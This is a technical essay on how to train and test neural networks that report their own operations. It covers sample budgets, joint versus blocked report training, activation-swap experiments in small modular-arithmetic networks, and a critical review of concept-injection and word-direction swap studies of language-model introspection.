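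Another remedy is to train a simple baseline first and keep only the questions it gets wrong. The experimenter then has to train a fresh baseline on the remaining questions, because the old one is certain to fail on them. In the arithmetic family, some questions are easy to rule out in advance. If x is 0, the answer does not depend on a, and if both inputs are 0, all 841 operations give the same answer.

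### A budget

To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, the experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent samples. For an accuracy of 95 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, n is 1,825. An accuracy near 50 per cent would need 9,604.

Sampling is pointless for checking the function in the small family. Each operation has only 841 inputs, so testing all of them takes less than half as many runs as testing 1,825 samples and leaves no uncertainty. The experimenter can test the procedure with activation swaps like those in InterpBench. Sampling is more useful here because each operation has 707,281 ordered pairs of inputs and each swap takes two runs.

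The table assumes five seeds, two controls, one written description per operation, and one minute to read each description. One control is a network trained without a report, and the experimenter fits a probe to it afterwards. The other is a network trained on shuffled reports.

| Check | One operation, one network | 841 operations | Five seeds | Five seeds, with both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
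| Function, on every input | 841 runs | 707,281 runs | 3.5 million runs | 10.6 million runs |
| Procedure, with 1,825 swaps | 3,650 runs | 3.1 million runs | 15.3 million runs | 46.0 million runs |
| A person reads the descriptions | 1 minute | 14 hours | 70 hours | 210 hours |

For a network with about 200,000 weights, a single GPU should finish all these runs in minutes.

The accuracy on held-out operations is harder to estimate precisely. If the experimenter holds out 168 of the 841 operations and the report is right on 95 per cent of them, the margin of error is 3.3 points. As with the 40 unlabelled keys, testing each operation on more inputs does not reduce this margin. A margin of one point requires about 1,825 held-out operations. Arithmetic modulo 97 provides enough, because the family then has 9,409 operations and a fifth of that is 1,881. The full function check then takes 88.5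 million runs per network, or 1.3 billion for all 15, which is still feasible for networks this small.

Comparing the report with a control takes more data than measuring either alone. To estimate the difference between two accuracies near 95 per cent to within one percentage point, the experimenter needs about 3,650 samples from each, although fewer may be enough if both are tested on the same questions.

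Variation between seeds can easily become the largest source of uncertainty. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of five networks has an uncertainty of about 5 points either way, however many questions each network answers. Reducing that to one point would take more than 60 separately trained networks. Measuring every network to within one point is therefore wasteful before finding out how much the networks differ.

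Human analysis takes far longer than any of the computing. Yudin gives no working times, but if a specialist needed a week for each procedure in each network, four procedures in 15 networks would take 60 weeks. The work could take much less time, because the same four shapes appeared in all five of Yudin's networks and only their orientation differed. After the first network, the specialist would mostly be looking for familiar shapes in new coordinates, which a script could do.

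## Training the report and how it changes the network

After checking the labels, the experimenter can train the network to produce the report. The training method determines what a correct report is evidence of, because training to reduce the report's errors can change the network that the report describes.

### Ways to train a report

A report head selects from a fixed list of operations, and the experimenter can remove it later without affecting any answer. A language model that reports in words can describe an operation that nobody listed, but it usually produces its answers and its reports with the same weights, so it has no separate part to remove. It also learns to reproduce a reference description word by word. If the reference is "triple x, then add five times y", training penalises the model for writing "3x + 5y", although both descriptions are true.

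The experimenter must also decide which weights the report's error may change. Training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the experimenter blocks the gradient below the report head, the report's error changes only the head's weights.

| Arrangement | What the report's error changes | What the report describes |
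|---|---|---|
| Head added to a finished, frozen network | The head | The finished network |
| Head trained alongside the main task, gradient blocked | The head | A network shaped by the main task alone |
| Head trained alongside the main task, gradient allowed | The head and the layers beneath it | A network that the report has helped to shape |
| Frozen target with a separate explainer | The explainer | The target |

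The first two arrangements are forms of probing. An experimenter can also add a head to a finished network and then train every layer further. This changes the network too, but the experimenter can save a copy beforehand and compare its activations with those of the changed network.

### The joint loss

When the report and the main task train together, the experimenter minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{report}}$$

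where λ sets the importance of the report. The add-or-multiply network used λ = 1. So does the code that the author of the July 2026 post published with an earlier article, which simply adds up the errors of all the outputs.

If θ now stands for the weights in the shared layers and φ for those in the report head, one step of plain gradient descent changes them by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{answer}}}{\partial\theta} + \lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{report}}}{\partial\theta}\right), \qquad \Delta\varphi = -\eta\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{report}}}{\partial\varphi}$$

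where η is the step size. At λ = 0 the head learns nothing. As λ grows, the shared layers increasingly serve the report, and at some point the main task suffers. Blocking the gradient removes the λ term from the first equation and leaves the second as it is, so the head still learns but the layers develop as they would without it.

In practice, λ matters mostly for the shared layers. The author's code uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. The report head receives gradients only from the report, so λ largely cancels out, and the head learns at about the same speed whether λ is 0.1 or 10. The shared layers receive gradients from both the report and the main task, and λ sets their relative weight.

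The effect on those layers is easy to work out for a head with two outputs. Let h be the vector at the "=" position, and let w_add and w_mul be the weights with which the head scores the two operations. Let p be the probability the head gives to "multiplying", and let t be 1 if the network should multiply and 0 if it should add. Leaving out the rescaling before the output, the report's error pushes h in the direction

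$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{report}}}{\partial h} = (t-p)\,(w_{\text{mul}} - w_{\text{add}})$$

Training the report pushes the network's activations in the direction w_mul − w_add on every multiplication problem and in the opposite direction on every addition problem. The push is strong while the head is wrong and fades as p approaches t. Training therefore separates the activations for the two kinds of problem along a single line, and a researcher would later find this separation and call it the network's representation of its operation.

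### A naming head, no head and a random head

The July 2026 post describes an experiment on this effect. The author trained three versions of the same small network on the same task. One had a head trained to name the rule, one had no such head, and one had a head trained to predict a random label. The last version tests whether an extra output makes a difference regardless of what it predicts.

All three versions solved the task equally well. When the rule was demanding and built from several features, the network formed a separate readable axis for it in every run with the naming head and in no run without it. The worst run with the naming head was more readable than the best run without it, and longer training did not close the gap.

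The author also tried a simpler rule, in which the operation depends on whether one input is a square modulo 97. With this rule, an axis formed in about two of five runs without a report and in all five runs with a report.

Once the report head is accurate, the direction w_mul − w_add separates the operations in the vector the head reads, so a linear probe on that vector has to succeed. The informative result is that networks without a report head lacked an axis separating the operations, even though they applied the rule correctly.

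The samples are small. For the simpler rule, seven of the ten runs formed an axis, including all five with the naming head. If the report made no difference, this would happen 1 time in 12, so it is weak evidence of an effect. The post does not give the number of runs for the harder rule, where only five runs formed an axis, all in the naming version. If each version had five runs, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 3,003. The post has not been peer reviewed, and it describes these results in words, with the readability scores available only in the published logs.

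The random head is also a weaker control than it appears. With random labels, t is 1 on about half of any group of similar problems and 0 on the rest. The pushes on h then point in opposite directions and largely cancel, so this head has no consistent effect on the layers.

A better control would be a head that learns something real but irrelevant, such as whether b is even. The author's earlier code already contains an output of this kind. The formula predicts that this head would produce a readable axis for the parity of b, which would not be self-description. If that axis appeared, the three-way comparison would show that training on a label makes the label readable, whether or not it describes an operation.

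### Does the report create the rule?

The author goes further and concludes that the network's description of its rule is its knowledge of that rule. On this view, a network that doesn't report its rule only calculates, as a calculator does. Requiring the network to name its rule turns the rule into a distinct thing that can be read and transferred, and the author calls the result primitive reasoning.

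The three versions are equally accurate, which is a problem for this view. If the network applies the rule just as well without the axis, training it to report did not create the rule. At most, the training created the axis, which is a trace of the rule. Even that doesn't always require a report, since two of the five networks with the simpler rule formed an axis without one.

The author supports this with two observations about timing. In networks with a naming head, the rule was almost perfectly readable by epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems), while the answers were still no better than chance. The author takes this to mean that the network learns to name the operation before it learns to perform it. But a network that can't yet add or multiply has no operation to describe. By epoch 1,000 it had learned to sort the inputs, as a network trained on the report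 alone would. This observation is evidence against reading the report as self-description, at least at that stage.

Without a naming head, the harder rule also became fairly readable early in training, then became less readable while accuracy stayed high. With the naming head, it stayed readable for all 40,000 epochs. Training the report therefore seems to preserve a trace that the network forms anyway.

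Weight decay may explain the fading. In the earlier code, it shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step, so a weight that training does not otherwise maintain loses about 63 per cent of its size in 1,000 steps. If the three-version experiment used the same setting, any axis that the main task did not need would disappear unless the report kept it in use. This could be tested by training with the report, then setting λ to zero and continuing to train. If the axis fades while the answers stay correct, only the report was maintaining it.

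The network may still represent the rule when the axis is missing, since it somehow has to produce different answers for the two kinds of problem. The rule might be at another position or layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The author also argues that a report head differs in kind from an ordinary output because an ordinary output uses existing structure, while a report head leaves a gap that the network must fill with something presentable, true or not. The equations don't support this distinction. The answer head's loss also pushes h along differences between that head's output weights. The report loss also depends on content, because it compares every report with a label. The random head left a gap that the network could never properly fill, yet no axis for the rule formed there. The author blames the same mechanism for the invented references that language models sometimes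 produce, but none of the post's experiments test this.

Joint training can create, or at least preserve, the representation that the experimenter wanted to detect, so an accurate report from a jointly trained network shows what the network can be made to represent. The experimenter needs a network that the report never influenced to learn what was represented before joint training.

Holding out some operations helps only partly. In the design with arbitrary keys, a correct report on the 40 unlabelled keys depends on something the network learned from the main task. But training the report on the other 160 keys may have created the axis, and it may be efficient for the network to process the unlabelled keys through the same mechanism. The report on those keys would then be correct about the operation, even though the axis it relies on might never have formed without report training.

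### Predicting activations instead of naming operations

A network can also learn to predict its own activations, which requires no names for its operations. In Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, this made networks simpler. The researchers added outputs that predict the values in a hidden layer, and trained them together with an ordinary classification task:

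$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,\lVert \hat h - h\rVert^2$$

Here L_c is the classification error, h is the vector of n hidden activations, ĥ is the network's prediction of them, and w_c and w_s set the importance of each part.

In this loss, the target h and the prediction both depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the error by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. An operation label such as "adding", by contrast, stays the same whatever the network does.

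Premakumar and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, with ten runs of each network. They removed the extra outputs before measuring complexity, so that all the networks had the same structure. They measured the spread of the weights in the final layer and the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many effective dimensions a trained network uses. Both were lower in networks that predicted themselves, and the threshold generally fell further as w_s increased. The researchers had to tune their estimate of the threshold partly by eye, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size.

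Accuracy changed little in most cases and rose slightly on the film reviews. But digit networks with only 64 or 128 hidden units failed to learn the digits properly when the researchers set w_s to 20 or 50, while networks with 256 or 512 units still learned them. A suitable weight for a report depends on the size of the network, so it isn't safe to copy λ from someone else's experiment.

Whether this is self-modelling in any interesting sense is doubtful. In the digit networks, the extra outputs read the same hidden layer that they have to predict. If W is the matrix of weights for these outputs, and we ignore constant terms, the error is

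$$\frac{1}{n}\,\lVert (W - I)\,h\rVert^2$$

where I is the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged. The error is zero if W = I, because the outputs then copy the hidden layer. It is also zero if every activation is zero. The classification task rules out the extreme case, but the network can still reduce the error by shrinking its activations.

In an online discussion of the work, the researchers said that W moved only part of the way towards copying. A reader suggested comparing self-prediction with a plain penalty on large activations, which might simplify the network just as much. The researchers agreed this was worth trying but argued that the two methods are not equivalent, because the self-prediction error also depends on how activations vary together. The paper compares self-predicting networks only with networks that have no extra task, so its results don't show whether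 a plain penalty would have the same effect.

Premakumar and colleagues also suggest that a network trained this way would be easier for others to predict. This would help interpretability, but they measured only complexity.

Together with the July 2026 post, the result shows that adding an output can change a network's internals with almost no effect on its accuracy. That fits older research on multitask learning, which Rich Caruana surveyed in 1997. In multitask learning, one network is trained on several tasks that share layers. An experimenter therefore can't conclude that the report hasn't changed the network's internals just because its answers are the same.

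The results on self-prediction also suggest a risk for labels that describe procedures. If the experimenter keeps updating these labels as the network changes, the correct report depends on the network's weights, as it does in self-prediction. Training could then favour a procedure that is easy to report over the one the network would otherwise have used. This pressure would be less direct than in self-prediction because no gradient passes through the labels, but the report's effect on the shared layers could still determine which of two procedures the network learns when both give the same answers.

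### Describing a frozen network

With the frozen target that Li and colleagues use, none of this can happen. For a question q about a target M, an interpretability method T supplies the true description T(M, q), and the explainer learns to give that description a high probability:

$$L_{\text{explainer}} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p\big(T(M,q)\mid q\big)\right]$$

No answer term is needed because the target isn't being trained. Training the explainer can't have created what it describes, because that was already in the target.

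To ask the explainer about an internal feature, the researchers take the feature's direction from the target and insert it into the explainer's input as if it were a word. If the two models use vectors of different lengths, the researchers add a matrix that converts the target's vector to the explainer's length, and they train this matrix along with the explainer's other weights.

The explainer needs training to describe its own operations accurately. When Li and colleagues inserted features into an untrained Llama model and asked it to define them, the best of five attempts scored 40.1 out of 100 with the automatic judge, compared with 76.2 for a trained copy. They also asked an untrained Qwen model whether removing a hint would change its answer. It predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, although removing the hint changed the answer in about half of the cases.

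These improvements could mean that training taught the model a new skill, or that the untrained model already had the knowledge and lacked only the means to express it. Freezing the target ensures that training did not create the described features, but it does not distinguish between these two explanations.

Li and colleagues call their method self-explanation only in a "looser sense", because the trained explainer describes the model as it was before training. They accept this because they think explaining existing models is more useful than strict self-consistency. Feature explanations call for further caution because the researchers give the explainer the target's activation, so it does not have to find that activation in its own processing.

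One training method keeps the two models closer together. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A matrix W becomes

$$W + BA$$

where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in the original. Switching the correction off restores the target exactly, so the same stored model can answer with it off and explain with it on. Li and colleagues found that a LoRA explainer scored 76.0 with the judge, practically the same as one with all its weights trained. A small correction can still change behaviour a great deal, however, and while it is explaining, the model is not the one it describes.

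The experimenter could measure how much this matters by repeating the original tests on the trained explainer. If removing a hint affects the explainer's answers the same way it affects the target's, a correct description of the target is also correct for the explainer. If the effects differ, scoring the explanations against both models would show which model they describe better.

Li and colleagues also mention training in the opposite direction, changing a model's behaviour to match its explanations. A doctor might well prefer a diagnostic model trained to follow the reasons it gives. But the explanation would then work as an instruction, so its accuracy would not be evidence that the model could describe itself.

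### Measuring what the report added

Training the report can't add representations to a frozen network, but a separate component must produce the report because the frozen network can't learn to. Joint training produces a single network that both answers and reports, but it may create what the report describes. When the network is small, the experimenter can use both methods and compare the results.

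This means training pairs of networks from the same random starting points, with the gradient blocked in one and allowed in the other. If A is the accuracy of the report on the unlabelled keys, the effect of letting the report reshape the layers is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{blocked}}$$

Suppose the joint networks score 90 per cent. If the blocked networks score 85 per cent, the main task had already organised the operations in a form that a linear head can read, and the report added little. If they score 15 per cent, barely above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, the readable form comes almost entirely from the report.

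A low blocked score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the network may represent its operations in a form that a linear head can't decode. A blocked head with extra layers might decode that form, but it might also compute the operation from a, b and the answer.

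## Testing whether the report follows the computation

To test whether the network uses a readable form of the operation to calculate its answers, and whether the report would change if the calculation did, the experimenter has to change the network's activations in the middle of a problem and see what happens to the answer and the report. Comparing joint training with blocked training shows where the readable form came from, but it doesn't answer either question.

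### Replacing one operation with another

Take the add-or-multiply network and the numbers 12 and 90. Because 12 is even, the network adds and answers 5. If it multiplied, it would answer 13, since 12 × 90 is 1,080, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 97. The experimenter tries to make the network multiply without changing the 12:

1. Run the network on many problems and record the vector at one position after one layer, for instance at "=" after the second layer.
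2. Average the vectors from addition problems to get μ_add and those from multiplication problems to get μ_mul. Let v be the direction from μ_add to μ_mul, scaled to length 1.
3. Run the network on 12 and 90, stop after the chosen layer, and replace the vector h with

$$h' = h + (v\cdot\mu_{\text{mul}} - v\cdot h)\,v$$

4. Let the remaining layers run, then read the answer and the report.

The formula sets h's component along v to its typical value for multiplication. It leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged, hopefully including whatever encodes 12 and 90. An answer of 13 means the edit switched the calculation, and an answer of 5 means it did not. Any other answer means the edit broke something.

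The experimenter has to leave out problems for which both operations give the same answer. The numbers 13 and 90 would be useless, because their sum and their product both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 97. Of the 9,409 pairs, 96 have to be left out for this reason.

| Answer | Report | Simplest reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to 13 | Changes to "multiplying" | Report and answer both depend on the edited state | The report head infers the operation from the new answer |
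| Changes to 13 | Stays "adding" | The report depends on something else, such as whether a is even | The report had already copied the state before the edit |
| Stays 5 | Changes to "multiplying" | The report depends on a state that the calculation does not use | The edit came too late to affect the calculation |
| Stays 5 | Stays "adding" | Neither depends on the edited state | The edit was too weak, or the network has a second copy |

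If the report follows the computation, it should change whenever the answer does. The strongest evidence against this is a result where the answer changes to 13 but the report remains "adding". If neither changes, the experimenter has learned very little and should try other layers and positions.

When both the answer and the report change, the experimenter still has to check whether the report head is inferring the operation from the inputs, 12 and 90, and the answer, 13. One way is to change only the part of the activations that encodes the answer, from 5 to 13, and leave the operation alone. If the report still switches to "multiplying", it depends on the answer.

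The experimenter should also count how often the answer and the report switch on the same problem. If an edit switches 60 per cent of the answers and 60 per cent of the reports, both may have switched on as many as 60 per cent of the problems or as few as 20 per cent.

### The test in small networks

The July 2026 post's author ran this kind of test in an earlier article on four-layer networks that do arithmetic modulo 97. The hypothesis was that if a rule takes a lot of computation to work out and several parts of the network use it, training should favour working it out once and storing the result at "=", where later layers can read it.

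The experiment therefore varied the rule that selects the operation and the number of readers, which are outputs that depend on the selected operation. A network with one reader outputs only the answer. A network with four readers also outputs whether the answer is even, whether it is greater than 48, and, through a report head, which operation applies.

Two rules required little computation. One used the parity of a, and the other used a learned key, an extra symbol with eight possible values, half of which stand for adding and half for multiplying. A third rule, which depended on whether a is a square modulo 97, required more. One further variant used the parity of a + b, and another chose among four operations based on whether a and b are squares.

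For each variant, the author trained five networks from different random starting points, but excluded one network with the key because it did not learn the task. The author then edited the activations at "=" alone, at the symbol that determines the rule, or at every position. In the variants with two operations, the author tried to turn multiplication into addition. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched, averaged over the networks, with the standard deviation between networks where the article reports it.

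| Rule | Readers | Edit at "=" | Edit at the rule's symbol | Edit everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is even | 1 | 19.7 ± 20.6 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| a is even | 4 | 14.9 ± 11.5 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Learned key | 4 | 4.2 ± 1.9 | 20.3 | 70.8 |
| a is a square | 1 | 30.1 ± 8.8 | 6.0 | 29.0 |
| a is a square | 4 | 59.2 ± 29.9 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| a + b is even | 4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Four operations | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

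The main contrast is between 59.2 per cent for the widely read rule that takes a lot of computation and 4.2 per cent for the key. The author concludes that networks with this rule store it at "=", while networks with a key look it up each time they need it. The last two rows are no better than chance, which is about 1 per cent with 97 possible answers. For the four operations, the author attributes this to the editing method, since the networks had learned to choose among the operations.

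The figures for "=" come from edits in the first three layers. As a control, the author also made edits after the fourth layer, where only a rescaling and the output heads remain. These edits switched about 1 per cent of answers in every variant, although the author had expected, according to comments in the code, that they would switch nearly all. The low rate makes sense because the network has already worked out its answer by then. It also supports the early-layer figures. The edit does not write the new answer directly, so after an early edit, later layers must have used the changed state.

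The conclusion about cost is much less secure. With the costly rule and four readers, the networks varied so much that an average of five could easily be off by 15 points. The author presents one network as the reference case, in which editing "=" switched 83 per cent of answers and editing *a* switched only 3 per cent, but on average editing *a* switched 42.1 per cent. Each network's score at "=" is also the best of 12 edits, and there is no evidence that the same edit would do as well on fresh problems.

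With only two operations, the two editing methods should have agreed, but the second gave higher figures for parity and lower figures for squares. This narrows the difference between rules that take little computation and rules that take a lot.

The comparison between one reader and four has a different flaw, because only the networks with four readers have a report head. The later three-version experiment suggests that training a report can create a readable axis by itself, so the rise from 30.1 to 59.2 per cent may be unrelated to the number of readers.

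Identifying squares may also be no harder for the network than identifying parity. The network receives *a* as one of 97 arbitrary symbols, and either rule divides those symbols into two groups. A network that multiplies by adding discrete logarithms might even identify squares without extra computation, because a nonzero number is a square exactly when its discrete logarithm is even.

### Reports that change when answers don't

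The author claims that the report often followed an edit that the answer ignored. The article's summary gives the rate as 85 to 99 per cent, but the rates in the article's table, which covers the five variants with a report head, range from 50.8 to 99.6 per cent.

Two rows of the table also contain figures that can't both be right if they refer to the same edits. For the costly rule, the table gives 59.8 per cent as the highest rate at which the report followed any edit, but 71.2 points as the average gap between the report's rate and the answer's. An average gap can't exceed the highest rate. The row for the key has the same problem, with 50.8 per cent and 68.7 points. The summary printed by the paper's code contains only gaps, so the column of highest rates probably shows gaps under the wrong heading. The true rates would then be at least as high as the printed figures, and the range of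 85 to 99 per cent might be about right, but the published table isn't enough to confirm it.

Part of the gap comes from how the author measured it. A quarter of the edits in the average come after the last layer, where they can hardly change the answer but can change the report, because the report head reads the edited vector. If every report followed those edits, excluding them would lower the average gap for the costly rule from 71.2 to about 62 points. The dissociation seems to remain, but it is smaller than the article suggests.

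The author takes it as evidence that the network contains both a state that steers the calculation and a separate "narrator" that describes it. The July 2026 post later called this a hint of a rudimentary self-model.

A simpler possibility is that the network works out the rule once and copies it to several places, and the calculation uses an early copy while the report head uses a late one. Editing the late copy would then change the report but not the calculation. In that case, the report head would be no more a self-model than a lamp wired to a calculator, which an engineer could switch on by hand without changing the sum.

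Both accounts predict that the report can change while the calculation stays the same, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The network's natural mistakes might. If the network should multiply but adds by mistake, a self-model of what it is doing should lead it to report "adding", while a copy of the rule would lead it to report "multiplying". The networks were 96 to 100 per cent accurate, so even the worst one made only about 75 mistakes on the 1,882 test problems, and many of those wrong answers may not match any operation. An early edit that switches the calculation could produce far more cases. Until someone runs such a test, the explanation with two copies is preferable because it assumes less.

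### Injecting a concept into a language model

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind on language models in 2025, in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the prompt tells a Claude model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials. On those trials, the researcher adds a vector for a concept to the model's activations. The model has to report whether it detects anything. Some models reported an injection on a fair share of the trials with an injection and rarely did so on the others.

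The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the input alone can't reveal whether one occurred. But an injection also puts the model in an unusual state, which means "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. The model could report correctly by detecting either one.

Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which only the prompt pushes the model towards a concept. In this condition, which they call "gaslight", the prompt contains lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept, and they don't change the activations. They used open-weight models because Lindsey's model is not available outside Anthropic.

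When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labelled prompt-only trials as injections. According to the appendix, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the normal trials, 10.9 per cent of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5 per cent of the prompt-only trials.

The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third choice. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with a conversational version of the prompt:

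| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Changed only the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model evidently detected some interference, since it reported it on 78 per cent of injection trials and 34 per cent of normal ones. But it was poor at identifying the kind. When it reported interference, it classified it as "injection" 52 per cent of the time after a real injection and 38 per cent after a prompt manipulation. That difference may not be reliable, because results varied widely between concepts. The researchers had also chosen the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best.

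These results weaken the claim that the reports track injections in particular, but they do not show that the models have no self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues point out that a genuine monitor could represent what is in a model's states without representing how it got there, and that researchers could probably train models to tell the two cases apart. Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen model to detect injections 95.5 per cent of the time with no false alarms. Such training may give the model a special-purpose detector, and its success is weak evidence of what the model could do before.

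According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the injected concept, and often just guess a common word. An intervention can therefore cause a model to report that something is wrong without determining which concept the model names.

Behavioural experiments alone may not show what the detector is. Singh and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper by Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, as a first step towards combining such experiments with evidence about the mechanism inside the model.

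### Swapping what a model is ready to say

The Anthropic finding that prompted the small-network experiments uses edits that resemble the add-or-multiply swap much more closely. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. To find them, they measure how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and average this over a thousand texts:

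$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Combining this matrix with the model's output weights gives one direction per word. To swap two words, the researchers put their directions into a matrix V, read the amounts c of each in the vector h, and exchange them:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

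where σ swaps the two entries of c. The code for the small networks includes the same formula, with the average vectors for adding and multiplying in place of the words.

These swaps often change a model's answer to match the new concept. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, but after a swap from "spider" to "ant" it answered 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

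To check whether the direction for "ant" simply contains some of the direction for "6", the researchers also swapped the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at layers about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

Swapping word directions also changes the model's reports. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model answered "Soccer", but it answered "Rugby" after the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one. This is less surprising because they picked these directions for their effect on what the model says. To test whether other directions would have the same effect, they built concept vectors by another method and split each into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part holds only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping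 it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The remainder had no effect when the researchers held the word directions at their normal values.

They also adapted Lindsey's injection test by starting the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. With nothing injected, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected the direction for "lightning", the model named lightning, and it named the injected concept in most trials overall. Because the setup supplies the claim of detection, the test measures only whether the model can identify a concept. The results were better than Lederman and Mahowald's argument would suggest, which may also be because the chosen directions make the model more likely to say the word.

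The most useful experiment for the present question gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
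| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Detected | Detected |

Across eight passages, the model named the new language and answered the questions accordingly in nearly every trial, while results on the last two tasks hardly changed. The report "French" matches the computation behind the answer "Victor Hugo", but not the one that produces the Spanish text. Whether a report follows the computation therefore depends on which computation the experimenter compares it with.

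*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the experiments, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning. This resembles the two-copy explanation for the small networks. In this account, the copy used for reports does more than produce reports, because the same edit also changes answers to questions that require reasoning.

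Results were less consistent when the researchers applied the same swap to many kinds of question. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another gave the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Number swaps worked least often, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere, or because its directions for number words don't match how it represents numbers.

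Spanish is also a feature of the input, not an operation. The experiment that came closest to testing an operation used a prompt that described past choices between A and B and led the model to either repeat the last choice or switch. The activations contained words for the appropriate strategy, and swapping them reversed the choice. Asking the model which strategy it was using would have made this a full four-outcome test, but the researchers did not do so.

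The small-network article suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a language model's written reasoning is just another narrator. The comparison is weak because a language model reads the steps it has written before it answers, whereas a report head's output never returns to the network. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word directions from Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it could not. Written steps can evidently perform part of the computation, though they may still omit or misdescribe the rest.

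### A rule that reports tampering

A report can pass all these tests without involving a second-order representation. The threshold rule from Singh and colleagues shows why. Suppose a vector normally has length 10, and an injection adds a vector of length 8 at right angles to it. The new length is

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 8^2} \approx 12.8$$

If injections raise the length of an activation vector from 10 to above 11.5, a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the length exceeds 11.5 will catch every one. The rule also passes an intervention test, because restoring the length to 10 removes the report and increasing it again brings the report back. But the rule responds only to length, much as the metal strip in a thermostat responds to temperature, and calling it a representation of tampering explains nothing more.

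Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would count for more, although none is conclusive:

- The state should generalise in a way that fits what it supposedly represents. A state that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just to long vectors.
- Later processing should use the state as information about the model itself, for example to lower its confidence or hedge its answer.
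- The state should track its supposed subject when the usual cue is misleading. The threshold rule fails here, because it misses an injection that leaves the length unchanged and gives a false alarm when ordinary text produces a long vector.

For the add-or-multiply network, the second item would require more than a report that changes with the answer. The network could have an extra task, such as signalling that its answer is unreliable when an edit has made it use the wrong operation. It would then have to compare the operation it is performing with the one the problem requires, though a simple circuit that detects a mismatch between two copies of the rule might be enough to do this.

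The same question applies to the word directions in Claude. *J-Space* relays a commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who find strong evidence that Claude makes information available throughout the system, but only preliminary signs that it represents its own knowledge, uncertainty and errors.

On a functional view, these requirements are too strict. A report performs the function of introspection, whatever the mechanism, if it depends reliably on the internal state it describes and isn't derived from outside cues. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally, but object to the stronger meaning that readers are likely to attach to phrases such as "introspective awareness".

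Interventions can test the functional view directly, and the view is enough for someone who only needs to know whether to trust a report. Its weakness is that it counts very simple devices as introspective, including the lamp on the calculator and any threshold rule that is right often enough. A functionalist can set a stricter standard by requiring one mechanism to report many different states, including some it was never trained to report, but this makes introspection a matter of degree.

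### Controls

A report and an internal state can also change together without either depending on the other. In the neurofeedback experiment by Aoki and colleagues, the models' own ratings of the sentences about sentiment became more positive along with the probe's readings. This happened regardless of what the scores rewarded, so the cause was probably something about the long, repetitive conversation. The models also departed from the fixed sentence about 6 per cent of the time, so even the fixed-sentence control needs checking.

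| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Test an input-only baseline on unlabelled keys | A report that the input alone could predict |
| Leave out problems on which both operations agree | Answers that look the same whichever operation the network used |
| Make a random edit of the same size | An effect that any disturbance would have |
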